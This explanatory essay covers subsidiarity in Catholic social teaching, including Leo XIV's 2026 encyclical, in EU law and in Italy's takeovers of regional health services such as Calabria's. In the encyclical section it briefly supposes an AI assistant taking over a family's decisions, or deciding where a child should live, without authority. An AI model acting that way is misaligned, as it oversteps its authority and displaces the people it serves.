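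Hittinger also insists that subsidiarity does not determine who has which function. His example is a 2001 meeting of bishops in Rome, where some people argued that the principle gave local churches more authority against the pope, and several bishops replied that it did not apply to the Church's own structure. He thinks both were mistaken, because divine law, natural law or human legislation must first assign the functions, and subsidiarity then governs how the bodies that hold them treat one another. He admits that where people cannot agree on the functions, subsidiarity is "a principle without matter".

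In a later *American Affairs* essay, "Social Pluralism and the Principle of Subsidiarity," he contrasts this with the theory that the state owns all public power and lends some of it to other groups when that is efficient. One of his examples is a 2007 Chinese order that required Tibetan Buddhist monks to get government permission to reincarnate. He also rejects the more liberal view that private groups are valuable mainly because they keep the state in check. On either theory, a group deserves protection only while it is useful for something else, so a government could replace a family with any arrangement that produced the same results. He adds that the state protects families and workers, who in turn help sustain the state, so a "higher" body often receives help as well.

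Hittinger's reading fits paragraph 79 best, since Pius says nothing there about the lowest level and accepts that some tasks have moved to larger bodies. It also explains why John Paul calls certain functions "properly" society's own. It fits less well with paragraph 80, where Pius argues on grounds of efficiency that the state should leave minor matters alone. The larger difficulty is that people disagree about which functions belong to whom. Most would agree that feeding a child belongs first to her parents, but there is no similar agreement about who should teach her about sex or decide on her medical treatment. Hittinger's version of subsidiarity depends mostly on some other principle to resolve those disputes.

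### 2026: technology companies as the highest level

On 25 May 2026, the Vatican published *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, on protecting the human person in the age of AI (Opus Dei, 2026). The encyclical treats subsidiarity as one of several principles of social teaching, alongside solidarity and the common good, and then devotes a chapter to technology and power (Leo XIV, 2026).

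According to *Freedom and Responsibility* (Pinheiro, 2026), Leo holds in paragraph 71 that subsidiarity applies especially to the digital revolution, where large economic and technological actors have replaced the state as the highest level. They exercise "de facto power over the conditions of everyday life" through their algorithms, data, expertise and platforms.

Pinheiro calls this the first time in centuries that states have not been at the top, but the idea has precedents. Pius wrote in 1931 that the people who controlled credit had reduced the state to a slave. In 2013, JSRI applied the principle to large corporations, arguing that they should avoid overbearing action but must help with problems too large for local bodies. Leo adds technology companies to the order of levels, above the state, so that rules written for governments now apply to them.

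Suppose a company provides the software a school uses to set and mark homework. If the company is the higher body, it should help the teachers to teach. It would be wrong to design the software so that the school gradually lost the ability to teach without it, even if the pupils' marks improved. The same would apply to a company whose AI assistant made a family's decisions about meals, money and school when the family could make them well with a little advice.

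Leo XIV connects these duties to a second principle, the universal destination of goods, which holds that the goods of the earth are meant for everyone and that private property must serve that purpose. According to Pinheiro, Leo extends this principle to patents, algorithms, digital platforms, technological infrastructure and data. A company might therefore owe smaller bodies some access to these things, as well as restraint in how it treats them. Leo also restates Benedict's warning that subsidiarity without solidarity only protects particular interests, while solidarity without subsidiarity becomes welfare that does not encourage responsibility.

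The ban on absorption carries over to technology companies much more easily than the permission to substitute. A company can have "de facto" power, which is power in practice, whatever the law provides, without having a right to use it. John Paul gave the substitute function to the state, for urgent reasons of the common good, and an AI company has no comparable public office. On Hittinger's reading, someone would first have to assign it the function. A company whose assistant reads a household's messages may know more about the hungry girl than the council does. That knowledge gives the company a reason to be careful, and perhaps to alert someone, but no authority to decide where she should live.

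Another passage that Pinheiro quotes offers a closer model for a helper without public authority. In paragraph 21, Leo writes that when the Church intervenes in civil life, it should act with discretion and follow the example of the Good Samaritan, who stops to help an injured stranger in the Gospel story. It should also remember that "what arises from urgent necessity cannot become the norm" and may not replace the responsibilities of civil institutions. The Church is an outside body here, as an AI system usually would be. The comparison allows emergency help without any claim to rule, but leaves open how an outside body should recognise an emergency.

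Catholic commentators have mostly welcomed the letter, with different emphases. Pinheiro, who works for the Acton Institute, an American free-market think tank, praises it as insightful and not hostile to technology. He counts the passage on companies among the letter's seven main points, which is notable because free-market readers usually apply subsidiarity to governments. He does not discuss whether governments should therefore restrain the companies, the question on which free-market and social readers would be most likely to disagree.

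*The Catholic principle guiding popes through tech upheavals* (Scheirer, 2026), an article in the Jesuit magazine *America*, places Leo in a line of popes who have responded to new technology with the same principle since the Industrial Revolution. In *‘Magnifica humanitas’*, its guide to the roughly 38,000-word text, the Catholic news site The Pillar gives more prominence to the text's criticism of transhumanism, the movement that hopes to use technology to overcome human limits.

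### How far the texts answer the five questions

The popes agree that a higher body may not take over merely because it would do better, which would matter a great deal if the higher body were an AI system more capable than everyone below it. They agree less about what does justify stepping in. The conditions they give include inability, weakness, inexperience and serious injustice, and no text sets a standard like the "significant harm" of English child-care law.

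The texts also do not require steps to be taken in a set order. John Paul discusses support before substitution and allows substitution only in exceptional circumstances, so it would be strange for the state to take over a task that a little money or advice could rescue. But he does not require the state to try money or advice first. The Compendium comes closest to setting out a procedure when it discusses democracy and requires that people at every level of the community be informed, heard and involved. The family meeting that English councils will have to offer would be one way to do this.

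Help can extend to doing the whole task, provided that the helper does not absorb the body it is helping. Under an English care order, for example, the council takes over the girl's care while her father keeps his parental responsibility. Adoption is harder to reconcile with this rule because it ends his role permanently. Hittinger requires intervention to aim at restoring the family, but a child cannot wait ten years for that. A defender could reply that restoration is a goal, and that when it has plainly failed, the girl needs a family more than this family needs its function back. The reply is convincing, but it makes her interests the final test, much as Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli do.

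The Catholic texts deal with when help must end much better than simple reversion does. Under them, once the father can look after his daughter again, it no longer matters that the aunt can do it too, or that she might do it better. Benedict's aim of emancipation suggests testing whether the father can manage a normal week without her. But the texts set no deadline or date for review. "As brief as possible" is easy to stretch when the helper decides what is possible, and a council department with staff and a budget may keep finding reasons to stay.

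The Compendium makes the common good the criterion for applying the principle, but none of the texts specifies who should apply that criterion. Hittinger warns that appeals to the common good can backfire, because a modern state will readily treat every good as common.

The omission seems to be deliberate. John Paul II writes that the Church "has no models to present" and is not entitled to prefer one constitutional arrangement to another. He does think it better for each public power to be balanced and kept within bounds by others, which would favour an independent court over a ministry that judges its own case. But he does not apply this to the substitute function, and independent judgment would be harder to arrange for a technology company that operates in a hundred countries and answers to different courts in each. Benedict's world authority could perhaps judge such a company, but someone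 would also have to judge the authority, since he wants subsidiarity to bind it too. Anyone who turns the principle into law, as the European Union did, has to decide who will judge disputes about it.

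## European Union law: the test for acting above the member states

The European Union borrowed subsidiarity from Catholic teaching, but it had to settle in law who judges whether a higher body may step in, a question the popes could leave open. The higher body is the Union, and the lower bodies are the 27 member states, with their regions and towns. The Union's executive, the European Commission, proposes most laws, which usually need the agreement of both the European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, where national governments sit. The Union's own institutions judge first whether a law follows the subsidiarity rule. National parliaments then have eight weeks to object, and the Court of Justice in Luxembourg can annul a law that breaks the rule.

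The rule is Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union. The European Parliament's *The principle of subsidiarity*, a factsheet, lists three conditions that the Union must meet before it acts:

- The matter lies outside the Union's exclusive competence. "Competence" means legal power to act, and it is exclusive where only the Union may legislate, as on customs duties. Most disputes concern shared competences such as the environment, transport, consumer protection and the internal market, within which goods, services, people and money can move freely between states.
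- The member states cannot "sufficiently" achieve the objectives of the proposed action, whether nationally or through their regions and towns.
- The Union can achieve those objectives better, because of the scale or effects of the action.

### Two tests joined by "and"

Article 5(3) combines a sufficiency test of whether the states can do enough with a comparative test of whether the Union would do better. Of the four possible situations, the Union may act in only one, when the states cannot do enough and the Union would do better.

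| Can the states achieve the objective sufficiently? | Would the Union achieve it better? | May the Union act? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | No |
| No | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes |

Suppose every member state inspects its playgrounds well enough to keep children reasonably safe, and a Union inspectorate would prevent a few more broken arms. The Union may not take over, because the states are already doing enough. The Union must also stay out if most states are failing to get teenagers to read but a Union campaign would fail too, because moving the task to the Union would not improve the result.

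Earlier versions of the rule had only the comparative half. In 1984 the European Parliament adopted a draft treaty and stressed that the Community, the Union's forerunner, should take on only tasks that states could carry out more effectively together than separately. A 1986 treaty used a similar criterion for environmental policy. Under either version, a more capable centre could have kept taking tasks from states that were managing them well. The states added the word "sufficiently" in 1992 to prevent this.

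The treaty also accepts only the scale or effects of a proposed action as reasons for judging that the Union would do better. The European Commission's *Annual Report 2024 on the application of the principles of subsidiarity* (2025) has an example of each. The case for a Union space programme rests on scale, since no single country could afford a large one. The case for common rules on information services for river traffic rests on effects, because more than 75 per cent of inland shipping in the Union crosses a border. On a natural reading, it would not be enough for the Union to have more capable officials than a member state.

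In practice the two tests tend to merge. In the Parliament's factsheet, the comparative test follows from the other one: the states cannot achieve the objective, and the Union can "therefore" do so more successfully. This inference often holds for cross-border problems. A country affected by smoke from its neighbour cannot solve the problem alone, and the Union can regulate both countries. But the inference does not hold in general, as the reading campaign shows.

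### How much the Union takes, and for how long

Under Article 5(3), the Union may act only "if and in so far as" the conditions hold, so a good case for acting on one part of a problem does not justify acting on the rest. A separate principle, proportionality, forbids action that goes further than the treaties' objectives require. This applies to the form of a law as well as its content. A directive sets a result and lets each state choose how to reach it, while a regulation applies directly in every state. The European Parliament's resolution *Application of the Treaty provisions related to the principles of subsidiarity* (2025) notes a complaint from the French Senate's European affairs committee that the Union increasingly prefers regulations.

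Article 5(3) does not require the Union to try lighter steps, such as money, advice or coordination, before it legislates, whereas English councils follow a sequence of lighter steps with a neglected child. In the 2025 resolution, the Parliament could only call on the Commission to consider, before creating a new agency, whether better coordination between national authorities would work.

Sometimes the lower body asks the higher one to step in. In 2024 the General Court, the junior of the Union's two courts, ruled on a competition case that a national authority had started and then asked the Commission to take over. The court found no breach of subsidiarity, but the companies have appealed.

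The rule is weakest at returning powers to the member states. In areas of shared competence, states may legislate only to the extent that the Union has not. Once the Union has regulated flavoured cigarettes, for example, states cannot legislate on anything the new law covers until the Union decides to stop exercising its power. A state cannot regain its power by showing that it could now handle the matter itself. Legislators may put an expiry date in a law, but Article 5(3) does not require them to.

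The Commission evaluates existing laws, partly to check whether they still comply with subsidiarity, and an independent board scrutinised 17 major evaluations in 2024. The Commission's annual report describes two, on the space programme and the border agency Frontex. Both found that the Union still added something the states could not provide alone. That may well be right, but a body that organises the review of its own powers is unlikely to give up many of them.

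### How the AI Act declares the test met

The AI Act, the Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, opens with 180 recitals, the numbered paragraphs that set out the reasons for a Union law. It deals with subsidiarity in one sentence of recital 176. That sentence gives the objective as improving the internal market and promoting trustworthy AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights and supporting innovation. It then states that the member states cannot sufficiently achieve this objective and that the Union can achieve it better. It gives no evidence for either claim, and nearly the same words appear in many other Union laws.

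In an earlier recital, the legislators argued that some states were already considering their own AI rules, and that if those rules differed, companies might be unable to sell the same system across the Union. The Commission had also discussed subsidiarity at greater length when it proposed the law in 2021. The recital's argument is a good one for products that cross borders, but it is a weaker reason for the Union to decide when a town's police may use live facial recognition on the town's own streets.

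### How national parliaments can object

Protocol No 2, which is attached to the treaties and equally binding, lets national parliaments object to a draft before it becomes law. Each parliament or chamber has eight weeks from the day an institution forwards the draft to send a "reasoned opinion", a formal statement of why the draft breaches subsidiarity. Each of the 27 member states has two votes, for a total of 54. A single-chamber parliament casts both of its state's votes, while each chamber of a two-chamber parliament casts one.

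| Objection | Share of votes | Votes needed out of 54 | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow card | One third | 18 | The institution reviews its draft, then keeps, amends or withdraws it and gives reasons |
| Yellow card on police or criminal justice | One quarter | 14 | The same |
| Orange card | More than half | 28 | If the Commission keeps its draft, the Parliament and the Council must decide whether it complies |

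National parliaments cannot veto a draft. Even if they cast all 54 votes against it, the Commission could keep it. The orange card, which exists only in the ordinary legislative procedure, would then let either the Parliament or the Council reject the draft on subsidiarity grounds. The Parliament would need a majority of votes cast, and the Council would need 55 per cent of its members, which is 15 governments. But under the Council's usual voting rules, a law needs the support of at least 15 governments to pass, so 13 can stop it by withholding their votes. It is therefore harder for governments to reject a draft for breaching subsidiarity than to block it because they dislike it.

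Reaching 18 votes also takes coordination. Within the same eight weeks, committees in many national parliaments have to notice the draft, read it, conclude that it breaches subsidiarity in particular and get their chambers to agree. The Commission excludes only August and the days from 20 December to 10 January from the count. A parliament that sends no objection makes the threshold harder for the others to reach, even if it agrees with them.

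### The right to strike, 2012

National parliaments have shown only three yellow cards. The first concerned the right to strike. In its 2007 judgments *Viking* and *Laval*, the Court of Justice had alarmed trade unions by ruling that industrial action against a company could restrict the company's freedom to do business in another member state, and that unions might have to justify such action. On 21 March 2012 the Commission proposed a regulation under which neither the right to strike nor companies' economic freedoms would take priority over the other. People called it Monti II, after Mario Monti, a former commissioner whose report had recommended new legislation.

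By the end of the eight weeks in May, 12 of the 40 parliaments and chambers at the time had objected. Seven were single-chamber parliaments with two votes each, and five were chambers with one vote each, so they cast 19 votes in total. There were 27 member states then too, and the threshold was 18. Without the Danish parliament's objection, for example, the total would have been 17, too few for a yellow card.

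The Commission withdrew the proposal that September, saying it was unlikely to win enough support, but denied that it had breached subsidiarity. The legal basis the Commission had chosen required every government in the Council to agree, so a single government could have stopped the regulation without any parliament's help. The yellow card showed the Commission early how much opposition there was, but it is hard to tell whether the card changed the outcome.

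Several chambers had also objected that the Union had no power to legislate on strikes. That objection is separate from subsidiarity, which concerns whether the Union should use a power it already has. Parliaments have only one official way to object, so they tend to use it for all their objections.

### The public prosecutor and posted workers

In 2013 the Commission proposed a European Public Prosecutor's Office to investigate and prosecute fraud against the Union's budget. Fourteen chambers in 11 states objected, casting 18 votes. A yellow card required only 14 of the 56 votes available after Croatia joined, because the lower threshold for criminal justice applied. The Commission examined the chambers' reasons, concluded that the proposal complied with subsidiarity and kept it.

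The governments then failed to reach the unanimous agreement they needed, and in 2017 a group of 20 states set up the office for themselves under a procedure called enhanced cooperation. The European Parliament's 2025 resolution attributes this to the yellow card. The unanimity requirement seems the more likely cause, since it allowed unwilling governments to stay out whatever their parliaments had written. The result was still good for subsidiarity, because the states that wanted the office got it without forcing it on the rest.

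The third yellow card came in May 2016, over a Commission proposal on posted workers, and the objectors lost. A posted worker is someone whose employer sends them to work temporarily in another member state, such as a Polish builder on a site in Belgium. The Commission wanted posted workers to receive the same pay as local workers under the host country's rules, rather than just its minimum rates. Fourteen chambers in 11 states again objected, this time with 22 votes against a threshold of 19. All of these states except Denmark were in central and eastern Europe, where firms competed partly on lower wages.

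The Commission replied that sending workers abroad is transnational by definition, and the proposal became law in 2018. This answer is hard to fault on subsidiarity, because neither Poland nor Belgium could set the terms for both. But the parliaments were worried that their workers would lose jobs under the rule, and a test of who should act does not settle whether the action is fair.

### Why parliaments seldom object now

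According to the European Commission, the number of reasoned opinions fell from more than 80 in 2013 to 14 in 2024, but it varied widely in between, with 65 in 2016 and none in 2019. Only 8 of the 39 parliaments and chambers sent any in 2024, and the Swedish parliament sent six of the 14. The drop is partly because there were fewer new proposals than usual that year, during the transition between Commissions. Parliaments also sent the Commission 238 comments in 2024 that made no claim about subsidiarity.

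The draft that drew the most opposition that year would have given large companies common rules for calculating their taxable profits. It received three reasoned opinions worth six votes in total, a third of the number needed for a yellow card. The Commission answered that states would still set their own tax rates.

By November 2025, the European Parliament had counted 577 reasoned opinions since 2009, three yellow cards and no orange ones. It also found little evidence that the Commission changes its proposals much in response. If so, national parliaments may object rarely because it is a poor use of their time, and the low numbers are not evidence that they are content.

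COSAC, the conference of national parliaments' European affairs committees, wants to make the procedure easier by giving parliaments ten weeks instead of eight and lowering the yellow card threshold to one quarter of the votes. Agence Europe's *Lowering ‘yellow card’ threshold for national parliaments would require treaty change* reports that the Commission opposes the lower threshold and says it would require a change to the treaties. The lower threshold would have made no difference in 2024, since one quarter is 14 votes and no draft received more than six.

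The European Parliament's 2025 resolution goes further, asking for twelve weeks, a "green card" with which national parliaments could suggest new laws, and a discussion about creating a separate "subsidiarity court". It also asks for a rebuttable presumption in favour of lower levels of government whenever it is unclear which level should act. Andreas Follesdal describes such a presumption as the core of subsidiarity, yet members still felt the need to ask for it. The non-binding resolution passed by 337 votes to 245, with 12 abstentions. According to Agence Europe's *European Parliament wants national parliaments to be involved*, Christian Democrats, conservatives and the far right supplied the majority.

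### What the Court checks

Once a law has passed, a member state can ask the Court of Justice to annul it for breaching subsidiarity. The Court has never annulled a law on that ground, according to a 2021 European Parliament working paper that the factsheet cites.

The pattern dates from the 1990s. In case C-84/94, the United Kingdom challenged a directive that limited working hours. The judges reasoned that once the Council had found it necessary to harmonise working conditions across the Community, this necessarily required Community action. No state can harmonise 15 countries' laws by itself, so the states failed the sufficiency test as soon as the Council chose its goal.

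In case C-233/94, Germany complained that the legislators had not explained how a directive on insuring bank deposits complied with subsidiarity. The Court agreed that they had to give reasons, but held that it was enough if the recitals made compliance clear, even without naming the principle.

In *Philip Morris* (C-547/14), a 2016 tobacco case, the Court applied a slightly stricter test. The Union had banned flavours such as menthol in cigarettes, both to remove differences between national rules and to protect health. The Court held that it must check whether the legislators were entitled to conclude, "on the basis of a detailed statement", that the Union could better achieve the objective. This test leaves the legislators plenty of room for judgment and includes only the comparative half of Article 5(3). The Court accepted, for the sake of argument, that the states might protect health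 better themselves, but it upheld the ban because separate national rules on flavours would have defeated the other aim, a single market.

The Court has been stricter when reviewing proportionality. In October 2024 it annulled a rule that made lorries used in international transport return to their company's home state every eight weeks. The legislators had added the rule during negotiations and could not show the basic facts on which they had judged it proportionate, so the Court did not need to decide whether it was. If the Court demanded similar evidence for subsidiarity, legislators would find it much harder to pass that test with one sentence in a recital.

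The Parliament complained in 2025 that the Court was reluctant to enforce subsidiarity, and warned that this reluctance could discourage states from suing. Its working paper had suggested a special chamber made up of the presidents of national constitutional courts. Such a chamber might correct a bias towards the EU, but national judges could be biased too.

### The French deputies' challenge

Protocol No 2 also allows a national parliament to bring a case through its government. The French National Assembly was the first to do so, in August 2024, when it asked the Court to annul an asylum regulation that requires all member states to help those that receive many asylum seekers. Each state can choose to take in some of the applicants, pay money, or provide support such as staff and equipment. A state that promises to take people in but doesn't may have to take responsibility for other applications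 instead.

Under French law, 60 deputies or 60 senators can require such an action, so a majority of the Assembly did not need to agree (Assemblée nationale, 2024). According to Courthouse News' *French bid to sink EU migration pact hits troubled waters*, the far-right politician Marine Le Pen and 87 other members requested this one, and the government had to pass it on.

Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta recommended on 4 June 2026 that the judges reject the case, in an independent opinion that does not bind them. Ćapeta writes in the Italian text, *Conclusioni dell’avvocata generale* (2026), that the deputies were free to sue even though the Assembly had not sent a reasoned opinion while the law was still a draft. But she considered only one of their five arguments admissible, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's press summary, *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-553/24* (2026).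 The deputies had objected that the Union lacked the power to pass the regulation, that it would cost too much and that nobody had shown it would be useful. In her view, these complaints were not about subsidiarity, so a parliament could not raise them in this kind of case. The remaining argument was that member states could have managed the arrivals better than the Union.

Judging that claim requires deciding what to compare Union action with. The deputies argued that the states could have coped alone or by cooperating with one another. If voluntary cooperation counts as an alternative, the Union could hardly ever act, because 27 governments can in principle agree on almost anything. If the only alternative is each state acting alone, nearly every cross-border problem passes the test. Francesco Maiani, a law professor at the University of Lausanne, told Courthouse News that Ćapeta had compared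 Union action with states acting alone, and that he hoped the Court would do the same. He thought "no reasonable person" would claim that single countries could distribute asylum seekers across Europe better than the Union.

He is surely right about that, but the choice of comparison also settles whether "cannot" includes "will not", which the treaty leaves open. Governments could have shared out asylum seekers voluntarily, but too few did. On Ćapeta's reading, the Union can act without waiting to see whether they change their minds.

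She was more demanding about reasons. She wrote that harmonisation should only be a means to some other goal, and that the institutions should explain why each law is necessary at Union level rather than rely on a formula. In this case she found their reasons sound. If the Court adopts her approach, it could no longer reason as it did about working hours, and a sentence like the one in recital 176 would not be enough unless the institutions made a fuller case elsewhere. The Court did not appear to have ruled as of early December 2026.

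### Who chooses the objective?

The legal scholar Gareth Davies criticized the Article 5(3) test in a 2006 article, *Subsidiarity: The Wrong Idea, in the Wrong Place, at the Wrong Time*. The test compares how well the states and the Union can achieve "the objectives of the proposed action", but the Union chooses those objectives because it proposes the action. Davies argues that the test accepts the Union's goal and addresses only who should pursue it, whereas the real disputes are about whether the goal is worth what the states would lose.

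If an English council adopted the objective of giving every child in the county the same dinner, no family could achieve it, however well it fed its own children, but the council could. The council would therefore pass both halves of the test and could take over the cooking from every family. The parents' objection that they don't want the same dinner as everyone else would be irrelevant to the test.

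The menthol ban and the French case both fit this description. Even if the states would have protected their citizens' health better, the Union also wanted a single market, which the states could not achieve separately. In the French case, the deputies objected to having a common asylum policy at all, arguing that it endangered essential functions of the state. The Council replied that the treaties call for such a policy, so pursuing it cannot breach subsidiarity. The Commission added that subsidiarity can be used to challenge the decision to pursue the legislators' objectives through this particular law, but not the objectives themselves. Davies criticizes subsidiarity for much the same limitation.

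Defenders of Article 5(3) can point out that the Union may pursue only the objectives set out in treaties the states agreed to. This protects the states from arbitrary objectives, but not from much else, since an aim such as improving the internal market can cover subjects as different as tobacco and AI.

A second defence is that subsidiarity is valuable as a procedure. The American legal scholar George Bermann argued in 1994 that judges are badly placed to decide which level of government would do better, but can check whether legislators seriously considered leaving a matter to the member states. Someone who has to write down why the member states cannot handle a matter may discover that they can, and others can challenge the reasons once they are public. Ćapeta's call for reasons specific to each law belongs to this tradition.

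The reply works only if somebody can reject a bad explanation, and so far nobody has. The Commission decides whether to act on a yellow card, and the Court has accepted every subsidiarity justification. The lorry case shows that a law can fall for lack of evidence, but the Court demanded that evidence under proportionality. Davies would also rely on proportionality, because it lets a court weigh what a law achieves against what the states lose. National parliaments cannot invoke it. The General Court held in 2024 that Protocol No 2 gives them a role only on subsidiarity, and Ćapeta reads the protocol the same way. A French deputy who accepts that only the Union could share out asylum seekers, but thinks the burden on France too heavy, would have to persuade her government to sue.

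## Italy: how a national government may take over from a failing region

Italy's constitution lets the national government do a failing region's work, or appoint someone else to do it. This goes further than European Union legislation, which leaves member states to run their own ministries and hospitals. Italy has 20 regions, each with its own elected council, and they run most of the public health service.

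### When the government may step in

Article 120 of the constitution, in the official English of Senato della Repubblica's *Constitution of the Italian Republic* (2023), gives the government three grounds for taking over from a region, province or town:

- The lower body has broken a treaty, another international rule or European Union law.
- There is serious danger to public safety.
- The takeover is necessary to preserve the country's legal or economic unity, and in particular to guarantee a minimum level of civil and social entitlements everywhere.

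Under the third ground, the test is whether a region's services meet a minimum, so the government may not take over a poor region's hospitals just because a richer region's are better.

Only the first ground requires the lower body to have broken a rule. If an earthquake destroyed a region's hospitals, the government could act on the second ground even though the region had done nothing wrong. None of the grounds depends on whether the lower body is unable or unwilling to act, so Italy avoids the Canadian difficulty. "Legal or economic unity" is much vaguer than the other grounds, and the Constitutional Court saw no need to define it when it interpreted the article in 2004.

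Article 120 allows the government to take over but does not require it to. It also requires Parliament to lay down a procedure that respects subsidiarity and "fair co-operation". The second principle, which Italian lawyers call *leale collaborazione* (loyal cooperation), obliges each level of government to deal openly with the others.

### A deadline, a hearing, then a commissioner

Parliament set out the procedure in Article 8 of *Legge 5 giugno 2003 n.131* (2003). Suppose a region has stopped offering the cancer screening that national law guarantees. The health minister proposes action, perhaps because one of the region's towns has asked for it, and the prime minister gives the region a reasonable deadline to restart the screening. If the region meets the deadline, it remains responsible for the screening.

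If the region misses the deadline, the cabinet must hear its side, and the region's president attends the cabinet meeting. The cabinet can then adopt the necessary measures itself, including new rules, or appoint a commissioner to act in the region's place. Either step must be proportionate to its aim, so a lapse in cancer screening would hardly justify taking over every hospital.

In cases of "absolute urgency", when delay would endanger the interests that Article 120 protects, the cabinet may act without setting a deadline or holding a hearing. It must immediately inform the State-Regions Conference, where national and regional governments meet, or a similar body for towns. The conference can ask the cabinet to reconsider, but Article 8 does not oblige the cabinet to change its decision.

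The cabinet therefore decides for itself whether it has grounds to step in, whereas an English council needs a court order to take a child into care. A region can challenge the takeover in the Constitutional Court, which decides conflicts of authority between the state and the regions, but Article 8 does not require the cabinet to wait for a ruling.

Article 8 also requires few lighter steps before a takeover. The deadline gives the region a last chance, but the government does not have to offer money, staff or advice first. The article sets no maximum term, review date or test for giving the task back, nor even a general condition like John Paul II's that intervention be as brief as possible. A region might argue that a takeover stops being proportionate once the reason for it has gone, but it would have to persuade either the cabinet that ordered the takeover or a court.

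### The Constitutional Court's defence of takeovers

In *Sentenza 43/2004* (2004), Italy's Constitutional Court (Corte costituzionale) explained how a takeover, which seems to contradict subsidiarity, can protect local power. The region of Veneto had given its towns twelve months to bring their planning rules for campsites into line with a regional law, after which it would appoint a commissioner to do it for them. The national government objected that, under Article 120, only it could take over from a town.

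The judges ruled for Veneto. They reasoned that if lawmakers could not provide for takeovers, the only remedy for one town's inaction would be to move the task to a higher level for every town. They called this absurd and contrary to subsidiarity. Their argument helps to fill the gap Pius XI left about the terms on which a large body may take over from a small one. But the argument depends on the takeover being exceptional and confined to particular tasks, since a commissioner who stayed for decades would in effect have moved the task to a higher level.

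The Court described the government's own power under Article 120 as extraordinary, meant for institutional emergencies of particular gravity. It then set four conditions for regions that take over from towns, drawing on its earlier rulings about the state taking over from regions:

- A law must define in advance when a takeover is possible and how it works.
- The task must be one that the town is obliged to perform, even if the town may choose how.
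- The region's governing body must carry out the takeover or decide on it, because the town's autonomy is at stake.
- The town must have a chance to state its case and to avoid the takeover by doing the task itself.

The second condition limits the commissioner to doing what the town was required to do. In Veneto, towns had to revise their plans, but each could decide some of the details. The same condition would allow a commissioner to do a great deal in a health service, because a region must balance its budget and provide essential care. The commissioner can claim to be enforcing these two duties while deciding which hospitals close and how many nurses to hire.

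### How Calabria lost control of its health service

Calabria, in the far south of Italy, had a commissioner in charge of its health service for more than fifteen years because of financial problems. *Disavanzi regionali e LEA* (Martino, 2026), a study for a public finance research group at the Catholic University in Milan, reports that regional health deficits across Italy peaked at about €6 billion in 2006. Part of the problem was the temptation that worried L. Jonathan Cohen. Martino cites 2009 research in which regions that expected the state to cover their deficits had weaker incentives to control spending.

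The state responded by attaching conditions to its help. Under rules from around 2010, a region with an uncovered deficit faces automatic tax rises, a freeze on replacing health staff and a ban on optional spending. If these measures do not close the gap, or if the deficit exceeds 5 per cent of the region's health funding, the region must agree to a three-year recovery plan to cut the deficit while providing essential care. These steps are lighter than a takeover, but they are closer to what Pius called urging and restraining than to help.

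Calabria's first plan dates from December 2009, according to Regione Calabria's *Atto numero 216 del 24 04 2025* (2025). The national government soon put a commissioner in charge of carrying it out, who made decisions about the plan that the region's government would otherwise have made. Regione Calabria's *Atto numero 274 del 30 06 2025* (2025) mentions two sub-commissioners who split the preparatory work.

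In November 2020 the cabinet named Guido Longo, a prefect, as commissioner (ANCE's *Consiglio dei Ministri n. 80 del 27 novembre 2020* (2020)). Prefects are senior officials who represent the national government locally. A year later the cabinet gave the job to Roberto Occhiuto, Calabria's elected president. He then ran the health service on behalf of the national government while also leading the regional government that had lost control of it. This kept decisions closer to the region but made it harder for voters to tell which government to blame for a closed clinic.

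### What happened to the deficit and to care

According to Martino's figures, Calabria had a deficit of €225.4 million in 2019, about nine years into the takeover, or 6.6 per cent of its health funding. The region had a small surplus in 2021, but the deficit returned and reached €118.5 million in 2024, or 3 per cent. Tuscany, which had no recovery plan, had a deficit of 2.8 per cent that year.

Italy also scores each region from 0 to 100 on prevention, care outside hospitals and hospital care, and a region must reach 60 in all three to meet the national minimum. "Care outside hospitals" includes family doctors, home care and mental health services. The last column averages the three scores using the weights Martino uses, which are 5 per cent for prevention, 51 for care outside hospitals and 44 for hospitals. All four regions had recovery plans.

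| Region | Prevention, 2017 → 2023 | Care outside hospitals, 2017 → 2023 | Hospital care, 2017 → 2023 | Weighted average, 2017 → 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calabria | 66 → 68 | 47 → 40 | 51 → 69 | 49.7 → 54.2 |
| Campania | 73 → 62 | 55 → 72 | 45 → 72 | 51.5 → 71.5 |
| Lazio | 86 → 63 | 58 → 68 | 71 → 85 | 65.1 → 75.2 |
| Molise | 74 → 58 | 31 → 73 | 41 → 62 | 37.6 → 67.4 |

Calabria's hospitals improved enough to pass, but its care outside hospitals was already failing in 2017 and got worse. Campania started from almost the same average as Calabria and ended 17 points ahead, and it ran a budget surplus every year from 2019 to 2024. Molise improved the most, but its deficit in 2024 was more than 10 per cent of its funding.

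The scores may also miss some of what matters to patients. In March 2025, a cabinet resolution, Consiglio dei Ministri's *Delibera del 7 marzo 2025* (2025), described Calabria's hospitals as being in a gravely critical state and a possible danger to people's safety. By then the national government had been responsible for the region's recovery plan for about fifteen years. A newspaper article, Pastore's *La sanità pubblica è in coda* (2025), describes an exodus of people seeking treatment elsewhere and waiting lists that push patients into private care.

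Occhiuto has pointed to progress since he became commissioner. In a statement that Corriere di Lamezia published, he said that the health service took an average of 55 days to pay its bills in 2022, down from 131 in 2021 and between 139 and 153 in each of the five years before that. He also said that he had established how much the service owed, which nobody had done in more than twelve years of national control. These are a politician's claims about his own record, but if the second is true, successive commissioners had tried to repair the region's finances without knowing the size of its debt.

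### The return of control in 2026

Politics ended the takeover at least as much as any measured recovery did. Galati (2025), in *Sanità, fine commissariamento?*, reported that in July 2025 Occhiuto had a new recovery plan ready and said he would press the government to end his own mandate as commissioner. According to Pastore, Calabria then received a solemn promise that the takeover would end, at a rally in Lamezia a few days before that October's regional election.

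On 22 April 2026 the cabinet declared the commissioner's mandate over. The Court of Auditors, which checks the legality of government acts, still had to review the decision, and in June it held the decision up and asked for clarification within 30 days (Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Fine commissariamento sanità, doccia fredda per la Calabria* (2026)). Without waiting for the court to clear it, Occhiuto announced on 24 June that he would sign his first health measures as a member of the regional government the next day (il Lametino's *Sanità, Occhiuto su fine del commissariamento* (2026)). It was therefore uncertain for at least a month whether the region had its powers back.

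The health minister, Orazio Schillaci, told Parliament on 29 July that his ministry and the finance ministry were still checking whether Calabria had met requirements set in April (Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Calabria*). The Court of Auditors then declared that it had nothing to rule on, which *Sanità in Calabria, la Corte dei conti non solleva rilievi* (Loria, 2026) reported as raising no objection. The declaration removed an obstacle to the exit but did not establish that Calabria was ready.

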